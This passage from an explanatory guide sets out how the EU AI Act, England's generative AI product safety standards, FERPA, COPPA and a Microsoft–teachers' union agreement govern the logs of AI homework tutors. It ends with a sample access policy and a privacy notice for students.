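Article 26 of the AI Act partly matches the conditions for effective oversight set by Sterz and colleagues, since the authority it requires gives overseers causal power and the training improves their epistemic access. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and it doesn't require a tutor's log to contain every word a student types. The AI Act alone therefore doesn't justify a school keeping all its chats for years.

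#### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply to educational systems from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It changes the dates but not the five articles.

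| Date | What applies in education |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | A ban on AI systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
| August 2, 2026 | A duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| December 2, 2027 | The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2030 | The final deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

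A high-risk system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The 2030 deadline applies to public authorities, which probably include most state schools, even if the design stays the same. A private school could in principle keep using an old, unchanged grading system, but vendors update AI products so often that few will stay unchanged for long.

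The ban on emotion recognition, the rule on telling users they are dealing with AI, and the EU's data protection law all apply now, even to an ordinary AI tutor. Schools must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, though the amended AI Act no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### England's product safety standards

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated on January 19, 2026, apply to AI tutors whether or not the tutors affect grades. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers and are not laws in themselves, but the department tells schools to always follow them in its training module *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025).

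Under the standards, a product for students should record prompts and responses, alert the school to harmful content, and notify the school's safeguarding lead (the staff member responsible for child protection) of worrying disclosures. The supplier should confirm the lead's contact details before activating the product. Teachers should also receive data on how long each student uses the product and how often students ask it to do their thinking for them. The message "can you just tell me x" would presumably count as such a request.

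But the department also says suppliers should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff and use the data for nothing else. Reports on students' personal and emotional engagement should not directly disclose what the students wrote. Read strictly, these limits would stop a developer from using a safeguarding record to fix the hint module, which is another reason to log the agent's decisions separately.

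Students should regularly receive a privacy notice in language suited to their age. Under the standards, developers should also avoid human-like characters, except in short role-plays with a clear teaching purpose, and should not prompt students to talk about personal or emotional subjects. A chatbot like Jordan would probably not meet these standards.

### US law and the Microsoft agreement

Two US federal laws cover much of the data in a tutor's log. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct misleading ones. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. Schools usually need consent to disclose records that identify a student. Without consent, they can share these records with a vendor that does work school staff would otherwise do, as long as the school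 controls how the vendor uses them. They can also share them with appropriate people in a health or safety emergency.

If a vendor keeps a log for a school and the log identifies a student, it probably counts as an education record. The school therefore should not promise students that their parents will never read a chat. Parents could also use their right to correction to dispute an estimate based on a copying mistake.

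The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Regulators have allowed schools to consent for parents when the vendor uses the data only for education. Revised rules, which companies had to follow by April 22, 2026, also require a written retention policy and forbid keeping children's data indefinitely. A grade 7 class often includes both 12- and 13-year-olds, so giving everyone the stricter protection is simplest.

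Both laws govern who may collect and see the data. Unlike the AI Act, neither requires a tutor to record its decisions or let a teacher override them.

Contracts can go further than these laws. In September 2026, Microsoft announced a legally binding agreement with the American Federation of Teachers. Boston 25 News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that the agreement covers every school with a Microsoft contract from November 1. Microsoft may not train AI on student or teacher data, except in narrow cases where the data could help protect students. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising or product development. The agreement also bans features designed to foster emotional attachment and requires Microsoft to explain to families in plain language how its tools work. Outside auditors will check that the company complies.

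Josh Golin, who directs the online safety group Fairplay, called the provisions meaningful but said they would be effective only if all AI companies signed up. Google, the main supplier of educational technology to US schools, had not said whether it would, and schools use thousands of products from smaller companies. Golin also feared that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use a tool, although the agreement doesn't address whether AI belongs in classrooms. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology praised the agreement for exceeding legal requirements and for sparing districts from negotiating alone. But she said it showed how hard it is to set standards without legislation.

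Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave $23 million to the AFT's training academy for teachers, so the union is not a fully independent negotiator. The audits should therefore matter more than the announcement. The reported terms cover what the company does with data, so each school still has to decide which of its staff may open a student's chat.

### An access policy for one hint

The policy below is for a homework tutor that does not affect grades. It covers the turn in which student s-4821 wrote "3x + 2 = 21. can you just tell me x" and received the hint about the bracket. The time limits are suggestions that a school would need to check against local law.

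| Who | What they can see | Purpose | For how long | How the student finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | The chat, any correction and a list of everyone who opened it | To learn and to dispute mistakes | Until the end of term | On the chat page |
| Mathematics teacher | The student's line beside the hint, and the rest of the chat after choosing a reason to open it | To help the student and correct the agent | Until the end of term | From the notice and the list |
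| Developer | The student's line and the agent's decisions, without a name or student number | To repair a fault | Until the repair, or the end of term at the latest | From the notice |
| Safeguarding lead | Nothing from this turn, but the student's name and the surrounding chat if a message raises an alert | To protect someone at risk | As child-protection rules require | From the notice, then in person unless that would increase the danger |
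| Auditor | A random sample of turns without names | To measure faults and check who opened chats | Until the audit ends | From the notice |
| Parent | Their child's record, on request, where the law allows | To check and correct it | While the school holds it | From the notice |
| Company that runs the language model | The text it needs to write the reply, without a name | To produce the hint | As briefly as the contract can secure, with no use for training | From the notice |

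The notice should be short enough for a student to read:

"An AI writes these replies. Your maths teacher can see where you got stuck and can open this chat to help you or to check the AI. You can see who has opened it. If you write something that suggests someone is in danger, the school's safeguarding lead will read it. People who fix the AI can see your work but not your name. Your parents may be able to ask for a copy. We delete chats at the end of term and don't use them for grades."

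A one-line version should stay above the message box, since K's experience suggests that students can forget who may be reading.

Letting students see who opened their chats could also discourage adults from opening them unnecessarily. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* cites a study in which people did less unnecessary checking on their partners when the partners could tell. Teachers are in a different position, but a teacher who knows that the student will see "opened on Tuesday to check a hint" has a reason to open only the chats they need to read.

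Before a developer or auditor sees the chat, the software should check it for other personal details as well as names. If a student mentions a family problem in the conversation around the equation, the developer should receive only the turn with the fault.

If the school later wants to use chats in grading, it should announce this in advance and use only new chats. In the EU, it should first check whether the change makes the tutor high-risk. If it does, the school must keep the required logs for at least six months, so it can't delete everything at the end of term.

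For the ordinary tutor, the school deletes the student's message and the link to s-4821 when term ends. The developer can still keep the equation, the bracket error and the correct hint, rewritten so that nothing connects them to a student, and use them to test next year's version of the agent.
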